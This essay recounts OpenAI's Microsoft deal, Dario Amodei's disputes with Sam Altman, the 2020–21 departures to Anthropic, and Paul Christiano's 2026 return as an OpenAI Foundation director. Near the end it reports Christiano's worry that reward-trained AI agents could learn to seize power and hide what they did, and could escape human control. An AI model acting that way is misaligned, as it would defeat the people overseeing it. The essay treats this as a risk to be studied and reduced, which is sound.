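When OpenAI announced Microsoft's $1 billion investment in July 2019, it said that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). For years the partnership also had a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. According to Willison, the clause apparently ended in April 2026. It would have suited people who worried about one company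 controlling AGI, but it is unclear who asked for it.

More is known about Amodei's part in this deal than in the other commercial decisions. He helped to pitch it to Bill Gates, although many members of his safety team feared that Microsoft would override OpenAI's ethical commitments. He then gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The promise to stop competing came first, and Altman accepted that demand. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. He recalled that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed".

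When Amodei confronted him, Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and got another colleague to confirm it. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he did not remember this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded in *OpenAI #16* that Altman *claims* not to remember it.

Amodei's figure of 80% is hard to justify from the Charter's text, which promises that OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" a safer project and doesn't mention a merger. Even if Microsoft had vetoed a merger, OpenAI could have stopped training models. But a rival close to AGI would probably have wanted OpenAI's researchers, models and computers, and handing all of these over would have been hard without something like a merger, so the veto did weaken the promise.

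Altman's denial probably did more lasting damage than the provision. A chief executive can explain why a company had to give a large investor an unwelcome right. But if Amodei's account is accurate, Altman denied that the provision existed, even though Amodei could read it aloud to him.

Even so, Amodei stayed for another eighteen months. He accepted his promotion five months after the argument and then trained GPT-3 on the supercomputer Microsoft built. He may have thought he could still do more good inside OpenAI, or he may have wanted to use the computer. As far as his notes show, he asked for conditions on the deal but didn't ask OpenAI to turn it down.

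### The view from outside in early 2020

Effective altruists outside OpenAI apparently knew little about these arguments. Hao published her article in February 2020, after three days at OpenAI's office and nearly three dozen interviews. She concluded that fierce competition and the need for money had eroded OpenAI's ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration, and that the company was obsessed with secrecy and its image. By then the Charter had acquired "a quasi-religious quality", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020).

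Several readers on the effective altruism forum took OpenAI's side. In *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, the person who started the discussion agreed with an AI researcher that the article had the tone of a hit piece without a revelation to justify it. Another reader suggested OpenAI needed no response beyond "don't trust Karen Hao in the future". Others thought this was unfair. One pointed out that people will expect a company called OpenAI to be open, and complained that its announcement of the Microsoft deal had practically promised AGI.

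By then Amodei had privately made some of the same criticisms as Hao, and he was in a position to know whether they were true. OpenAI's safety staff had reasons to keep quiet, including the hope of changing it from within. The readers who defended OpenAI may have assumed that these staff would speak up if something was badly wrong.

Amodei had argued for the Charter's most radical safety promise. But Musk, OpenAI's best-known founder, responded to the article by tweeting that his confidence in Amodei for safety was "not high", as Inverse's *OpenAI's idealism was no match for capitalism* reported.

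### Selling access to GPT-3

OpenAI released its commercial interface to GPT-3 in June 2020, eleven months after warning that building a product would change its focus. There were safety arguments both for controlling access to a model and for delaying its release, but Amodei, Christiano and Clark made no public statement at the time for or against the commercial release.

The best evidence that the group disliked OpenAI's new emphasis on products comes from six months later. On the day OpenAI announced Amodei's departure, it also put Mira Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships, citing her leadership in launching the interface. She said OpenAI would use its models to improve existing products and create new ones, which would give it experience of deploying AI safely. OpenAI expected Amodei's next project to focus less on products.

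Miles Brundage, however, said when explaining why he later left OpenAI that his teams had done important work on how it released its models. They had started its external red-teaming programme and led the work on the first several "system cards", documents that describe a model's risks and the tests it has undergone. A policy researcher who stayed could influence each release, even if he could not decide whether OpenAI became a product company.

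Hilton also thought that OpenAI sold access to its models partly to raise money and partly to learn about safety. But he believed that GPT-3 and its interface had created a competitive spirit around large language models, which OpenAI had not predicted. He thought this would have been difficult, but not impossible, to foresee.

### Who left

Forum readers compiled the names in *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* as the news came out. They used tweets, LinkedIn profiles and a list from Gwern Branwen, so some dates are approximate.

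| Who | When | Next organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Announced 29 December 2020 | Anthropic |
| Daniela Amodei | December 2020 | Anthropic |
| Jack Clark, Chris Olah | At about the same time | Anthropic |
| Tom Brown, Tom Henighan, Ben Mann, Sam McCandlish | By early 2021 | Anthropic |
| Nicholas Joseph | January 2021 | Anthropic |
| Amanda Askell | February 2021 | Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Early 2021 | Alignment Research Center, which he founded |

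Of the ten who went to Anthropic, Dario Amodei, Askell and Mann had self-described ties to effective altruism by the time they left, and Clark may have. Others in the table were engineers and researchers with no documented tie. Another employee, Jacob Jackson, left in the same months to work on his own project, same.energy, so not everyone who resigned that winter was part of the split.

### Why they left

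Both sides presented the parting as friendly. OpenAI said it supported the new project and looked forward to working with the people behind it. Amodei told a staff meeting that he was proud of what they had done together and that they shared the goal of safe AGI. His sister led the group's exit negotiations, which involved lawyers, so neither side had much reason to be frank.

Since then, people have usually explained the departures as a disagreement over safety. Fortune reported that Anthropic's founders left partly because OpenAI was putting too much emphasis on commercial products. Hao goes further in *Gods and Demons*, calling the split "The Divorce" and writing that the founders fundamentally disagreed with Altman and other executives about how seriously to take the possibility that AI would devastate civilisation. A former colleague who left OpenAI for other reasons recalled that safety-minded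 staff had objected to several decisions that sped up AI, and connected many of the departures with those objections.

There is evidence that some of these disagreements were sincere and began early. When Page, or whoever held his job, suggested in 2017 that OpenAI might coordinate AI companies and governments, Brockman saw a way to raise money. He proposed selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, including Russia and China, to avoid upsetting the balance between them. Amodei thought this amounted to treason and considered quitting. At the time, he was a salaried researcher at a small non-profit and had no rival company to promote.

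In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that distinguished two kinds of AI company. A "market" company tries to improve the world by selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A "public-good" company does safety research and addresses the dangers and opportunities that AGI would bring. He classed OpenAI as a market company and thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. He disagreed with OpenAI about the proportions, but had no objection to selling some products or building AGI, and he favoured scaling.

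Amodei has since emphasised trust. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he left OpenAI* quotes him asking in a Bloomberg interview why anyone would argue with a person when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them". He was blunter in his private notes, where he wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

In one example from the notes, Altman summoned the Amodei siblings some months after the Microsoft deal and accused them of plotting against him. He said he had heard about it from another executive. Daniela fetched the executive, who knew nothing about it, and Altman then denied having made the claim. The siblings began to shout at him. Hagey tells much the same story and adds that Altman had accused them of encouraging colleagues to complain to the board. Altman says he accused them only of "political behavior".

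Distrust of Altman did not depend on effective altruism. Sutskever, who has no documented tie to the movement and was never close to Amodei, told another director in 2023 that Altman should not have "his finger on the button". Earlier, about a dozen of OpenAI's top engineers had met secretly to discuss whether they could trust the founders, including Altman and Brockman. Farrow and Marantz found an accumulation of alleged deceptions in Amodei's and Sutskever's documents, each of which a reader might dismiss on its own, but no single conclusive piece of evidence.

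Hao connects the distrust with the fear of catastrophe. Many employees dislike a boss who tells people what they want to hear, but Amodei thought this boss might one day control the most dangerous technology in history, so he saw ordinary office deceit as a threat to humanity. If Hao is right, someone who took the danger less seriously might have put up with the same behaviour.

Hagey agrees that safety mattered, but she also describes a struggle over power and credit. Amodei felt Altman underplayed his contributions. In 2018 he was angry to discover that Brockman and Altman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. In March 2020 Altman asked the executives to review one another, and Brockman accused Daniela of using bureaucracy to get her way. She rebutted him point by point, and the argument became so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw the review. Hagey relied on current and former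 employees and people close to both companies' leaders, many of whom presumably had a side in these quarrels.

Near the end of 2020, Altman went to Amodei's house in a last attempt to persuade him to stay. Amodei said that he would have to report directly to the board and that he could not work with Brockman. By this account, he wanted to be free of the two men, and did not ask Altman to delay a model, limit the interface or restore the promise that Microsoft's veto had weakened.

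That fits distrust and a wish for independence better than a dispute over a particular safety policy. It doesn't show that safety was an excuse, because someone who has seen promises broken has good reason to ask for authority instead of another promise. But by the end of 2020, a change in OpenAI's safety policies probably would not have kept him, and starting a company gave him the independence that Altman would not give him.

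### Those who stayed

People who cared about safety ended up on both sides of the split. At the time, OpenAI's main alignment group, Reflection, had seven members, all of whom had worked on training models to summarise. The team's work is now the best-known product of OpenAI's early safety research. Hilton reported in 2022 that four of the seven were still at OpenAI and none had followed Amodei to Anthropic.

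One reader thought this gave the wrong impression, because many people who cared about safety had worked in other parts of OpenAI, including engineering, and Amodei took a substantial number of them with him. The departures also stopped most of OpenAI's work on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. Olah had led that work until he left.

Christiano had opposed the rapid scaling that Amodei pushed for, which may be why he started his own research centre instead of joining Anthropic. Jan Leike, who had worked with both men on the 2017 backflip experiment while at DeepMind, joined OpenAI at about the same time to lead its alignment research.

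In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new "superalignment" team led by Leike and Sutskever. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz that it got between 1% and 2%, which OpenAI disputes. Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024, and Leike complained that safety had taken "a backseat". Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by that August, including John Schulman, a co-founder, and Jeffrey Wu, who had worked on InstructGPT.

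Brundage left that autumn on better terms. He wanted to publish more freely and be less biased about the industry, and thought he had done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and did not expect OpenAI's leaders to find this controversial. He still recommended working at the company. OpenAI split his team among other groups.

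### Christiano's return

In September 2026 Christiano returned to OpenAI as a director of its non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. Axios reported that he would also join the company's board, but the foundation says he will only observe the board's meetings, without a vote. He also joined the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. He remains an adviser to the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will take no part in evaluating AI models or in anything involving OpenAI.

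The committee has more formal power over OpenAI's products than Amodei had. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, it can require the company to reduce a model's risks or stop its release, even when OpenAI's own safety rules would allow the release. One reader of Christiano's announcement objected that the greatest danger may come before release, while a company is training a model or using it internally.

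Christiano said he had joined because he thought AI might very soon escape human control. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own forecast ranged from several months to several years. Automated researchers could improve their successors, which would then work even faster. Companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and this might teach the agents to seize power and hide what they have done. He thought recent incidents had shown that this danger was more than theoretical.

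He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. If the world gets through the first year, his figures imply a risk of

$$1-\frac{0.85}{0.96}\approx 0.11$$

over the other two, or nearly 6% a year. He therefore expected the danger to grow. He described the numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he said joining the board did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices. He hoped a developer could do a lot on its own by slowing down when necessary and sharing evidence about risks, but he believed safety would ultimately require international coordination.

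Richard Ngo responded by resigning from Constellation, an AI safety organisation where he considered Christiano the biggest influence on strategy. He argued that AI companies had captured much of the field, and that people in it needed to speak honestly about them. He took Christiano's new role as a commitment not to do so. Ngo wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to act with too little integrity.

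Another reader replied that it might make sense for some people to give up their public voice to influence powerful institutions while others stayed independent. Christiano's statement was not flattering to OpenAI, but he acknowledged that being a director had led him to soften his tone, a mild version of what Ngo feared.

Another, older reason for doubt was the standard exit agreement Christiano signed when he left OpenAI in 2021, which barred former staff from disparaging the company. He first disclosed publicly that he had signed it when readers asked him about it after his appointment. He then gave a timeline and said he owned no OpenAI shares and had owned none when he joined the government. One of the readers who had raised the matter found his reply fairly reasonable, and had already said he trusted Christiano to resign and explain why if the job turned out to be useless.
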